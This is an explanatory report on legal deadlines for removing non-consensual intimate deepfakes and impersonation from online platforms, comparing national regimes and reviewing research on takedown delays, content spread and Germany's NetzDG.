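# What legal removal deadlines achieve against harmful synthetic media

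## How a removal deadline works

A removal deadline is a fixed legal time limit for taking content off an online platform. The time starts when a user reports the content or when an official or court orders its removal. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large social networks 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts. Other legislatures have since set deadlines for terrorist propaganda, fraudulent advertisements and, most recently, synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video generated or altered with AI to look or sound real.

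The two harmful uses of synthetic media that matter most here are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and impersonation. NCII consists of nude or sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent. It includes both real photographs and fakes; a sexual deepfake is a fake made with AI. Impersonation uses synthetic media to make a real person appear to say, do or endorse something, for fraud or political effect. Research by SWGfL, the organisation behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, cited by the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. That figure does not separate fakes from real photographs.

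### From creation to reappearance

In one invented case, a man uses a "nudification" app to generate a nude picture of a colleague from her profile photograph. In another, a fraudster clones the face and voice of a television economist to make a video in which the economist recommends a trading scheme. No removal deadline applies yet, because neither file is on a platform. Other laws may apply. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for producing fake intimate images.

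The man posts the picture to a forum, and the fraudster buys advertising space for the video. Automated checks sometimes stop a file at this point. One common check is hash matching, which Ofcom describes as turning a harmful image into a digital fingerprint and comparing new uploads with the stored fingerprints. A new fake has no fingerprint on file, so the picture and the video both go up and people start to see them.

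The person shown then has to find out, which can take hours or years. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a woman called Zoe described survivors who trawl the internet for pictures of themselves, some long after the abuse. The economist may hear sooner from viewers who recognise the face, though an advertising system that targets retired savers may never show the economist the video.

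The colleague must then find the platform's reporting form and identify the image. Under the British Act, she must also give contact details and declare that the content is an intimate image shared without consent, that she is the person shown or acts for that person, and that she is reporting in good faith. The economist can also submit a report, but it starts no statutory removal deadline in the United States or Britain, because the deadlines there cover only intimate images.

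The platform's staff or software may now check the content against the company's own rules and then against national law, and each check adds delay. If the platform finds a violation, it either deletes the content everywhere or blocks access in particular countries. Blocking the picture in one country may leave it visible to a relative of the colleague in another.

After a platform removes a picture, anyone who saved it can post it again, cropped or under a new title. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse lists survivors' fear that content will resurface as one of the harms they suffer. Some deadline laws partly address this problem. The American law extends to known identical copies, and the British law to copies that the platform identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". Copies on another platform need a new report.

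A deadline governs only two of these steps, the decision and the removal. It does not cover creation, posting or discovery, and it covers reappearance only where the law adds a duty about copies. Two measures of speed therefore need separate names. Time online runs from publication to removal. Notice-to-action time is the part of that period that follows a report or order, and it is the only part that a removal deadline limits. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) based their study, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, on time online because a platform can respond quickly to notices about content that has already been up for weeks.

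A short deadline helps most when people discover the content early. If the colleague finds the picture ten days after the man posted it and reports it at once, and the platform takes all the time allowed, the picture is online for 288 hours under a 48-hour limit and 243 hours under a three-hour limit, a reduction of about 16%. If she finds it after one hour instead, the shorter limit cuts the time online from 49 hours to 4, or by 92%.

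### Four choices in every deadline law

Lawmakers first have to decide what starts the deadline. A victim's report is the quickest trigger because it needs no official, but anyone can send one, including people with a grudge. An official order filters out bad reports but takes longer. A court order gives both sides the best chance of a hearing and is normally the slowest. In India, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, platforms have had to act on government and court orders within three hours since 20 February 2026, down from 36. For intimate images, a complaint starts a separate two-hour limit.

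The choice of trigger largely determines who judges legality. Where a report starts the clock, the platform decides, at least at first. The British duty lapses if the provider "considers" that the content is not intimate image content, or that the reporter is neither the person shown nor acting for that person. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the government can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to help platforms decide. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contains the intimate image duty, gives the decision on illegal weapons content instead to an authorised officer, who sends the platform a removal notice.

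The third choice is what content the deadline covers. A narrow definition helps reviewers work fast. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, whether real or fake (the Act calls fakes "digital forgeries"). The UK government defines intimate image content by reference to the criminal offence of sharing an intimate image of a person without consent, which also covers images that only appear to show the person. India's three-hour limit applies to unlawful content in general, so it can cover both the economist's video and a political post.

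Last, the law has to attach consequences to removing too late and to removing wrongly. For late removal, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. British law requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the 48-hour deadline, so one late removal does not by itself prove a breach. But a company whose systems fall short risks a fine of up to 10% of global revenue, and ignoring a formal Ofcom decision about intimate images is a crime. Under other laws, a platform can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

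A platform usually risks far less by wrongly removing content than by missing a removal deadline. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shields platforms from claims over removals they make in good faith. The British Act requires a fast-track complaints procedure for people who reported an intimate image, but an uploader who believes the platform removed something lawful has to use the ordinary procedure. This raises the concern that platforms will overblock, meaning that they will remove or restrict lawful content.

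A heavy fine pushes companies towards overblocking only as far as they expect to pay it. Let p be the probability that a reported image is unlawful, L the cost to the company of leaving an unlawful image up, and C the cost of removing a lawful one. A company that counts only money removes the image when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is the American fine of $53,088 and C is an invented $100 for the loss of an annoyed user, the company removes anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of being unlawful. But if the regulator pursues only one missed removal in a thousand, the expected value of L drops to about $53, and the threshold rises to about 65%. The same law can therefore lead companies to remove images carelessly or to neglect reports, depending on how strictly the regulator enforces it.

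The main regimes combine these choices as follows.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Window | Content | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act (former) | User complaint | 24 hours if obviously illegal, otherwise generally 7 days | Posts that break listed criminal laws | Fines of up to €50 million |
| EU, terrorist-content regulation | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | Terrorist content | Fines, up to 4% of global turnover for persistent failure |
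| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Intimate images, real or AI-made, and known identical copies | $53,088 per violation |
| India, 2026 rules | Government or court order; a complaint for intimate images | 3 hours; 2 hours for intimate images | Unlawful content, including synthetic media | Loss of safe harbour |
| UK, 48-hour duty | Report from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Intimate images, real or AI-made, and substantially similar copies | Fines of up to 10% of global revenue; defying an Ofcom decision is a crime |
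| Taiwan, anti-fraud law | Notice from the authorities | 24 hours | Fraudulent advertisements, including impersonation | Administrative fines |

Most of these laws are too new to have much of a record. Enforcement of the American removal duty began in May 2026. The British duty came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law, but the regulator, Ofcom, has not finished the accompanying guidance. Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that platforms can take to comply, and in September it promised to consult by the end of the year on changing them to reflect the 48-hour deadline. On 25 November, Ferguson (2026) reported on that consultation in *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images*.

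The European Union, by contrast, sets no deadline in hours for most illegal content. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), the general law on online platforms that replaced Germany's in 2024, a platform that learns of illegal content must remove it "expeditiously" to keep its safe harbour, and must process notices "in a timely manner". This lets reviewers spend longer on hard cases, but a victim cannot point to the hour at which the platform broke the law. Truong and colleagues describe the change as a move away from enforceable time limits.

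### Consent and falsity

The harm a short deadline does to lawful content depends heavily on how easily reviewers can recognise unlawful content. Copyright infringement of a well-known film is easy to recognise. The studio supplies a reference copy, software finds a match, and an unknown account that has posted the whole film almost certainly has no licence. The reviewer needs little beyond the file and the studio's records.

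A reviewer cannot tell from a video file alone whether the person in it consented to its publication, and so whether the upload is lawful. For example, an adult performer may publish a video on her own page, and a former partner may post the identical video elsewhere to humiliate her. People can also withdraw their consent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create duties to verify that people in pornography agreed to its publication, including duties for cases where somebody has withdrawn that agreement. The Act does not set a method for doing this, but it orders a government review of the subject within a year.

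Sexual deepfakes are easier to review in one respect, because few people agree to the circulation of AI-made nudes of themselves. Some do, though, and a reviewer still has to establish that the image shows a real person and that this person made the report. Asking for an identity document would help with the second point, but it would make a distressed victim give more personal data to the company that hosts the image. Trusting the declaration on the form is quicker, but a malicious reporter can sign it as easily as an honest one.

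Impersonation is hard to judge because a reviewer must establish that the content is false. Software may be able to show that AI produced the economist's video, but that doesn't settle the legal question. The economist might have approved an AI-dubbed translation, or a comedian might have made the clip as an obvious joke. A politician can also report a genuine but embarrassing recording as a fake. India's rules try to limit what counts as synthetic content by requiring that it appear real and by excluding good-faith edits such as colour correction and noise reduction. A reviewer with three hours still has to find out what the person actually said or approved. An official order shifts that work from the platform to a government, which may itself be the target of the video.

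### What counts as success

Exposure, meaning how much people see the content before it is removed, is the most direct of four outcomes worth measuring. Truong and colleagues split it into prevalence, the average share of users' feeds that illegal content takes up; impressions, the number of times users see it; and reach, the number of different users who see it. One person who views a deepfake five times adds five to impressions and one to reach. Harm differs from all three because it also depends on who sees the content. A sexual deepfake that reaches thirty classmates may hurt its subject more than one that reaches thirty thousand strangers. For a fraudulent advertisement, the number of likely victims among the viewers matters most.

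Overblocking is harder to count because removed content is no longer public and platforms rarely let researchers see it. A high removal rate alone doesn't show whether a platform is overblocking, since it could result from accurate reports or from indiscriminate deletion.

Platforms pay for reviewers, software, legal advice and record-keeping to meet a removal deadline, and the cost rises in steps as the deadline gets shorter. A company with one small team can meet a 48-hour limit on most days, but a three-hour limit requires either staff on duty at night and on weekends or automated decisions without human review. Large platforms can spread this cost over many more users than small ones.

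Finally, outsiders can verify only part of what platforms do. Platforms publish transparency reports on the notices they received, what they removed and how fast, but these typically give only aggregate times from notice to action, so nobody can use them to work out how long a given item was visible. The EU's public database of moderation decisions records when individual items were posted and removed. However, platforms file more than 99% of removals as breaches of their own terms rather than as illegal content, so the database gives only a partial view of how they apply the law.

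## How much faster removal reduces spread: an audit and simulation of five platforms

Since September 2023, large platforms have had to file each moderation decision they make in the EU in a public database, the Digital Services Act Transparency Database. Truong and colleagues used its 2024 records to calculate how long illegal content had stayed online, then used the results in a simulation to estimate how much less it would spread if platforms removed it faster.

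### How long illegal content stayed up

The researchers used only the small minority of records in which the platform itself had classified the content as illegal. They excluded LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had filed too few such records, and X, whose data looked suspicious. They then fitted a survival curve, P(t) = e^(−t/τ), to the records of the other five platforms. P(t) is the share of items still online t days after posting, and τ is the mean time online.

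The curve describes a platform that removes the same fraction of the remaining items every day. With a τ of 6 days, that fraction is about 15%, so 37% of items are still up after six days and 5% after eighteen. The last column below applies the fitted curve to the first 48 hours after posting.

| Platform | Records | Fitted mean time online | Still online after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 72% |
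| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 94% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 98% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 99% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 99% |

The curve fits short delays reasonably well, but it underestimates how many items stayed up for very long periods, so Truong and colleagues call their mean delays optimistic. The database also omits anything that platforms never found, so the true delays are longer still. However, selecting records by year of removal may have biased the means upward, because a platform that removed a batch of old uploads in 2024 would look slower than it was with new ones.

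Only TikTok's records include removal times for NCII. The mean was 6 days across 12,271 records, the same as for TikTok's illegal content overall. The NCII category does not separate sexual deepfakes from real photographs. TikTok took a mean of 54 days to remove fraud and about one day to remove content involving child endangerment.

YouTube's mean of 286 days is a poor guide to how it handles intimate images, because about 92% of its records concern copyright. Its means for other categories ranged from 12 days for hate speech to 2,362 days, or six and a half years, for privacy violations. The privacy mean is probably that high because people were complaining about very old videos.

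### Simulating removal

Researchers cannot ethically post illegal material to see how far it spreads, so Truong and colleagues built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which artificial users follow simple rules. They started with the follower network of 58,296 real Twitter accounts that had shared news links. They kept a densely connected core of 10,006 accounts and removed follower connections until each account had about 180 followers.

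At each step of the simulation, an account posts something new, reshares an item from its feed or does nothing. Accounts tend to reshare items that are appealing, recent and popular, and a few accounts are far more active than the rest. About 1% of new posts are illegal, and most of those come from a tenth of the accounts. At every step, the simulation removes each remaining illegal post from all feeds at once with probability 1 − e^(−1/τ), which reproduces the survival curve from the audit.

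The researchers simulated mean removal delays from 2 hours to 739 days, comparing 70 runs at each setting with 70 runs in which nobody removed anything. When the mean delay was under about nine hours, removal cut prevalence, impressions and reach by 95 to 100%. With a mean delay of one day, it cut impressions and reach by only about 60%. The reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly as delays grew, but beyond about 46 days removal had no noticeable effect on prevalence either. TikTok and Facebook have mean delays short enough for removal to reduce prevalence somewhat, while Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube do not.

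That comparison between platforms is limited because Truong and colleagues simulated one Twitter-like network and changed only the delay. Their result for YouTube is therefore for a 286-day delay on a site where posts lose attention as quickly as tweets. YouTube videos attract viewers for much longer, so a late removal there probably prevents more than it did in the simulation. The results held when the researchers varied the amount of illegal content, its concentration among users and the structure of the network, but they checked only prevalence this way.

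As Truong and colleagues note, a removal deadline would not deliver the simulated reductions, which come from shortening the whole time content stays online. Most platforms' transparency reports for 2024 gave a median notice-to-action time below 24 hours, and reports under the German and Austrian laws for 2022 showed platforms removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. The researchers infer that much of the delay they measured came before anyone detected or reported the content.

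If an intimate image is on TikTok for the average six days and the platform takes the last 24 hours of that to act on a report, a three-hour limit would shorten the total from 144 hours to 123, or by about 15%. The real split between time before and after a report is unknown, because the medians in the transparency reports are not specific to illegal content and can't be subtracted from the means in the audit.

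### Half-lives and early reports

The effect of faster removal also depends on how quickly people see the content. Suppose an item's views per hour halve every h hours (its half-life). Removing it t hours after it is posted prevents the views still to come, which are a share 2^(−t/h) of all the views it would otherwise have had.

If an image has a half-life of 24 hours and its subject reports it as soon as it appears, a platform that takes the full 48 hours to remove it prevents 25% of the views, and one that removes it in three hours prevents about 92%. If the subject finds and reports the image after three days, removal comes 120 or 75 hours after posting and prevents about 3% or 11% of the views. The three-hour limit still prevents 3.7 times as many views as the 48-hour limit, but each day of delay in reporting halves the number of views that either limit can prevent.

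Half-lives differ widely between platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes estimates by S. M. Graffius of 105 minutes for a Facebook post, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) measured Twitter views directly by checking the public counters of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and again after a day. The median tweet received half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. Putting these values into the formula gives the following shares of views prevented.

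| Half-life | Immediate report, 48-hour limit | Immediate report, 3-hour limit | Report after 3 days, 48-hour limit | Report after 3 days, 3-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes (Twitter) | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 105 minutes (Facebook) | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 19% | 90% | 2% | 7% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 85% | 99% | 67% | 78% |

If a post is reported immediately, the shorter limit makes the most difference at a half-life of about 11 hours, where it raises the share of views prevented from 5% to 83%. The difference is smaller on much slower platforms, where the 48-hour limit already prevents most views, and on much faster ones, where most views happen before either limit expires.

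Some platforms remove items before the deadline, which makes removal somewhat more effective than the table implies. With a 24-hour half-life, removing every item at exactly 48 hours prevents 25% of views. If removal times follow the audit's survival curve with a 48-hour mean, the share rises to about 42%, because the early removals prevent more additional views than the late ones allow. A one-day mean gives 59%, very close to the simulation's 60%. With a nine-hour mean, however, the formula gives 79% and the simulation at least 95%. One likely reason is that posts in the simulation take time to build up through resharing, so early removal prevents most of their views.

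The formula's weakest assumption is a constant half-life. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) gives it some support, reporting that views of Facebook content fell roughly exponentially over several days. But according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), news and entertainment posts took a median of three hours to collect half of their likes, shares and comments, and had collected only 83.5% after 48 hours. With a constant three-hour half-life, practically all of the engagement would have arrived by then. On these figures, removal at three hours prevents about half of the engagement and removal at 48 hours about a sixth.

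The long tail matters even more in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, which predates the audit. They treated posts as a self-exciting process, in which each post triggers further posts at a rate that declines with time. If one harmful post directly triggers an average of n others, and n is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts, counting the first. Removing every harmful post at a fixed age lowers n to m, which reduces the average total by a share (n − m)/(1 − m).

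They estimated the model from tweets posted between July and December 2022 under two sets of hashtags. For #climatescam, with 479,051 posts, n was typically 0.75 and the half-life about 7.5 minutes. Removal after 24 hours lowers n to about 0.65, which shortens the average chain by 29%, from 4 posts to 2.8. For #americafirst and a variant of it, with 278,899 posts, n was 0.44 and the reduction was only 13%. Removal reduces the spread of more contagious content by a larger share because the posts it prevents would have triggered more posts themselves.

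In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a 24-hour limit reduces the spread even of posts with a half-life of 7.5 minutes. This result depends on their choice of a power law, under which about 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post still arrive after the first day. If the rate of responses instead halved every 7.5 minutes, practically none would arrive that late, and the benefit would vanish. Schneider and Rizoiu also count the 24 hours from posting, so a limit that starts with a report would achieve less. They attribute the 24-hour limit to the DSA, but that law contains no such number.

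Two studies of real removals on Facebook give lower figures than the simulation. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues followed posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021 and estimated how much engagement the deleted posts would otherwise have attracted. In normal weeks, the median deleted post had been up for 21 hours, and deletion prevented about 21% of the predicted engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began to remove older posts, which prevented less than 1% of the predicted engagement. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025), Edelson, Kovba and colleagues estimated the share prevented at 24 to 30%, using newer data in three languages that Northeastern's figures are also based on.

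The comparison is rough, because it sets a median of 21 hours against a mean of one day, and likes and comments against views. Even so, the gap between 21% and the simulation's 60% is wide enough to suggest that the simulation is too optimistic about fast-moving feeds. Neither study shows how intimate images spread. The removed posts in the newer study were mostly spam, and the researchers in the older study could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post.

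### What a count of views leaves out

Truong and colleagues assume that illegal posts are as engaging as legal ones, and note that their model underestimates the harm from delay if illegal posts are more engaging. Whether sexual deepfakes are more engaging probably depends on the victim. A fake of a famous actress may spread across a whole platform, while a fake of a schoolgirl may circulate among a few dozen people who know her and never reach a public feed, so an average curve describes neither case well.

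In the model, accounts also see only what the people they follow have posted or shared. This is a serious omission for TikTok, where the main feed is full of recommended videos from strangers. Recommendations could speed up the early spread, so that each hour of delay allows more spread than the model predicts. They could also revive an old video weeks later, so that even a late removal prevents a good deal of spread.

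The model assumes that every removal is complete and permanent, with no country-specific blocking or re-uploads, so it overestimates the effect of a single removal. But Truong and colleagues hold users' posting habits constant, which leaves out any deterrent effect. If people post fewer illegal images because they expect quick removal, faster action reduces spread more than it does in the simulation.

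Even a perfect forecast of views would be a poor measure of harm from NCII, because the harm depends so much on who sees the image. A woman may be hurt most by her father or employer seeing it. No deadline helps if that person sees it in the first ten minutes, but a removal that prevents only 3% of views may still prevent the most harmful one if that person would otherwise have come across the image a year later.

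Search results are the clearest example of views that don't decay with a half-life. An image that comes up when someone searches for a woman's name may get only one or two views a week, but they come from people looking for her in particular, such as a recruiter or a new partner. If these views arrive at a constant rate for a year, removal on the tenth day still prevents 97% of them, and a platform that then takes 48 hours instead of three lowers that figure by only about half a percentage point. The finding that removal achieves nothing after 46 days therefore applies to circulation in feeds and is no reason to ignore an old image. The victim may also suffer simply from knowing that the image is public, and that distress lasts as long as the image is online, regardless of who sees it.

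The half-life is also misleading for impersonation in advertisements, because an advertiser pays for each new audience. While the money lasts, a fraudulent video can reach roughly as many new potential victims each day as it did the day before. This makes TikTok's 54-day mean delay for fraud more worrying than the same delay would be for an ordinary post, although that figure also covers other kinds of fraud.

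### How far to trust the platforms' data

All the delays in the audit come from the platforms' own records, in which later work has found many faults. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion records from eight platforms for March to October 2024, which falls within the audit's year. TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn had all filed some records that dated the removal of content before its publication. TikTok filed more than 12,000 of these on a single day in May.

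Such errors make up only about 0.1% of TikTok's records for that day. But a narrow filter can retain a disproportionate number of bad records, as Tessa and colleagues warn, and Truong and colleagues used a very narrow one. They did check for implausible dates, and discarded 2,949 TikTok records that gave 1 January 2000 as the posting date.

X's records are the least credible. In 2024 the company reported that it had acted on everything without delay and that people, rather than software, had made 99% of the decisions. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media, which reviewers struggle to identify by hand at that scale. Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change from the first months of the database.

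In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports and adjusted the database to match, but the problem persisted. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports, for the second half of 2025, with 630 million database records from the same months. All eight platforms departed from the instructions in some way, and all eight reported figures that conflicted with their database records.

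Some of the largest discrepancies between the platforms' transparency reports and the database concern actions that followed a user's notice, the kind that a removal deadline governs. X reported 388,095 of these actions, while the database contained none labeled that way. Snapchat reported 2,961, but the database contained about 1.76 million. YouTube reported roughly twice as many as the database contained. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish which source was more accurate, and different ways of counting may explain part of the disagreement.

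The label for synthetic media is no more reliable. X applied it to almost all of its roughly 218,000 records, and TikTok never used it. A researcher measuring how long sexual deepfakes stay online would therefore have no usable data from X and no way to identify the fakes in TikTok's data. Late filing also makes it hard to follow an incident as it unfolds. The median delay between a decision and its record reaching the database was 31 days for X and almost 18 days for TikTok.

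Better filing would solve only part of this. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) assessed the database's design and concluded that it lacks key data for monitoring the spread of illegal content. The database has no field for when a platform detected an item or received a report. Truong and colleagues propose adding one, along with simple figures on how many people had seen the item. Regulators could then tell whether an image stayed up for six days because nobody reported it or because the platform ignored the report.

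## Germany's 24-hour rule and the EU's one-hour rule: effects, wrongful removal and cost

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) produced some of the timing data that the EU database lacks. From 2018 until the DSA displaced it in 2024, the law required large social networks to publish how many complaints they received and how quickly they removed posts after a complaint. Economists have also studied its effects on hate speech and violence. The EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content has applied since June 2022, and the hour starts with an official order rather than a user's complaint.

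Legislators aimed these laws at hate speech and terrorist propaganda, and the studies of NetzDG's effects concern hate speech. The studies' estimates of how much hate declined don't transfer to synthetic media, because a reviewer can often judge a hateful post from its words but needs facts from outside the file to tell whether synthetic media is false or was made without consent. The evidence on how companies sort complaints, which failures regulators punish and what a review team costs is more useful here, because these depend more on the law's design than on the type of content.

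### What NetzDG required

In 2015, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would review most reports of illegal content within 24 hours. In early 2017, the youth-protection body jugendschutz.net tested this by reporting illegal posts as an ordinary user. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. When jugendschutz.net reported the same content under its own name, the platforms removed nearly all of it, according to the federal government's evaluation of the law (Bundesregierung, 2020). The platforms could evidently recognise the posts as illegal, but they gave less weight to reports from ordinary users.

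NetzDG made the promise a legal duty. It applied to networks with more than two million registered users in Germany and covered 22 categories of offence, according to ITIF's *Germany’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025). After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove clearly illegal content and generally seven days to remove other illegal content. It had to keep what it removed for ten weeks as evidence. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months.

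A platform could take longer than seven days if the legality of a post depended on whether a factual claim was false, or if the platform referred the decision to a recognised self-regulation body. The first exception would have applied to much impersonation, such as the video of the economist. The final list of offences also included breaches of intimate privacy through pictures, which the original bill had left out, so the law covered some NCII.

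The maximum fine was €5 million for an individual and €50 million for a company. Fines were for a deficient complaints system, so a single late removal was not an offence in itself. The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), also required the regulator, the Federal Office of Justice, to ask a court to confirm that a particular post was illegal before basing a fine on its illegality. The final law kept this safeguard.

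### Complaints, removals and missing context

Wagener and Cade (2023) compiled the platforms' figures for 2022 in *Government Mandates to Remove Content Are Ineffective, Costly, and Anti-Competitive*. They work for the research centre of a technology trade association and were arguing against a similar law in the United States. The totals below combine their figures for the two halves of the year, and the last column counts removals of posts that broke German law but none of the platform's own rules.

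| Platform | Complaints | Removals | Share removed | Removed only under German law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 1,777,364 | 272,354 | 15% | 936 |
| YouTube | 516,298 | 82,867 | 16% | 930 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 416,665 | 67,471 | 16% | 3,272 |
| All | 2,710,327 | 422,692 | 16% | 5,138 |

Wagener and Cade call the other 84% of complaints false positives. But the platforms decided which complaints were justified, so that share may include illegal posts that reviewers failed to recognise. Some percentages in Wagener and Cade's table are also unreliable. The table lists a false-positive rate of about 98% for YouTube, but its counts of complaints and removals imply 84%.

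In their first reports, for the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter reported making more than 90% of their removals within 24 hours of the complaint, and Facebook about three-quarters. These figures cover only posts that a platform decided to remove. A post that a reviewer wrongly judged lawful and left up did not count as late, so a platform could report fast removals while rejecting most valid complaints.

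The numbers in the last column of the table are small because of the order in which platforms reviewed posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, explain that reviewers typically checked a post against the German criminal code only if it had passed the platform's own rules. A swastika that violated both would normally count as a breach of the platform's rules.

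Andres and Slivko (2021) point out in *Combating Online Hate Speech* that platforms also had a reason to prefer their own rules, because removing content under them avoided the legal consequences of a NetzDG decision. Wagener and Cade treat the 5,138 removals as the law's entire contribution, which would be right only if, without the law, the platforms would have received the other 417,554 complaints, upheld them and acted just as fast. A removal deadline is meant to speed up removals that might have happened anyway, and their method does not count that effect.

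Differences in reporting forms distorted the comparison further. Facebook's first report listed only about 1,700 complaints, against more than 200,000 each at YouTube and Twitter. YouTube and Twitter had added a NetzDG option to their ordinary reporting menus, while Facebook counted only complaints made through a separate form that people struggled to find. Heldt's *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019) describes the low informative value of these first reports as one of the law's main weaknesses.

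The same problem can arise with NCII. If a woman reports a fake nude through the general "nudity" option, the platform may remove it within an hour but not count the removal in any figures on the legal duty. If she uses the statutory form, the platform may still remove the picture under its own nudity rules. An outsider therefore can't tell from the totals whether the deadline made any difference.

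### Fines for paperwork

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook for under-reporting complaints. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues give the amount as €2 million in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), while Andres and Slivko give €5 million. Andres and Slivko cite a 2021 news story about "penalties" in the plural, so their figure probably includes a later fine. In 2022 the office fined Telegram a total of €5.125 million for having no proper reporting channel and no legal representative in Germany.

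By the end of May 2020, the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings, some 1,330 of them in response to outside reports, according to a later Bundestag document. It had dropped 583, nearly all of which concerned complaint handling, and had imposed one fine, which was not yet final. The 2017 bill included an estimate of about 520 proceedings a year, and the actual rate was close to 600. Yet even using the larger estimate for Facebook, the recorded fines against Facebook and Telegram total about €10 million, a fifth of the maximum for one company.

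In April 2023 the office began a proceeding against Twitter over its failure to remove unlawful posts about a single person, which was closer to the law's central purpose. But the DSA, which began to apply to the largest platforms that August and to the rest in February 2024, replaced most of NetzDG, including the 24-hour limit. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, was again for breaching transparency duties. A separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open when Tonneau and colleagues wrote.

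Regulators have reason to pursue paperwork violations first, because a missing form or a wrong total is easy to prove. To impose a fine for leaving up illegal posts, they need a ruling on the posts themselves and evidence that the failures were systematic. Cases involving intimate images may be easier, since a victim can provide the picture, the time of the report and a statement that she did not consent. For impersonation, the regulator would still have to prove that the content is false.

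### Effects on hate speech and violence

Andres and Slivko tested whether NetzDG changed what people posted on Twitter. They studied 602 users in Germany and 735 elsewhere, mostly in Austria, who all followed far-right parties. The sample contained 160,474 tweets about migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019, half before the law took effect and half after. They scored each tweet from 0 to 100 using Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text hateful or insulting.

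They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in Germany. The average toxicity score fell from 45.4 to 42.0 in Germany and rose from 40.3 to 42.8 in the comparison group, a raw difference of 5.9 points. After adjusting for differences between users and months and for events such as elections and terrorist attacks, the researchers estimated a reduction of 2.2 points, about 5% of the average score. They found a slightly larger drop of 2.6 points for attacks on people's identity and no clear effect on threats, which were already illegal and are poorly recognised by the software.

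The number of tweets that the software classed as very likely identity attacks fell by 11%, or about one per user every three months. A placebo test that pretended the law had started a year early found no effect. In the raw figures, German tweets became less toxic while Austrian tweets became more toxic. The estimate is correct only if German tweets would have followed the Austrian trend without the law, and the main risk is that something else made the Austrian tweets more toxic.

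Jiménez Durán and colleagues avoided that assumption by comparing users within Germany. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, and compared users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter with everyone else. Toxicity among the first group fell by 19% of the average score. It fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), compared with non-followers.

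The 19% estimate is probably too high. Some people were in the most toxic quarter because they were unusually angry just before the law, and they would have tended to calm down anyway. Being an AfD follower does not depend on past tweets in the same way, and the 5% estimate for AfD followers is very close to Andres and Slivko's result.

Both research teams could collect only tweets that were still online. Toxicity in their samples could therefore have fallen because Twitter deleted the worst tweets, because users wrote milder ones, or both. Andres and Slivko attribute the drop to self-censorship, while Jiménez Durán and colleagues think removal and deterrence both contributed. Neither study can separate the effect of the 24-hour limit from that of the fines, reporting buttons and public reports that Germany introduced with it, so a law with the same fines and a three-day limit might have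 reduced toxicity as much.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied the law's offline effects using records of 10,080 crimes against refugees in 4,466 German municipalities. They expected the law to matter most where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. After it took effect, municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD followers per head had about 1% fewer of these crimes than they would otherwise have had. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The researchers conclude that moderation made attacks harder to coordinate.

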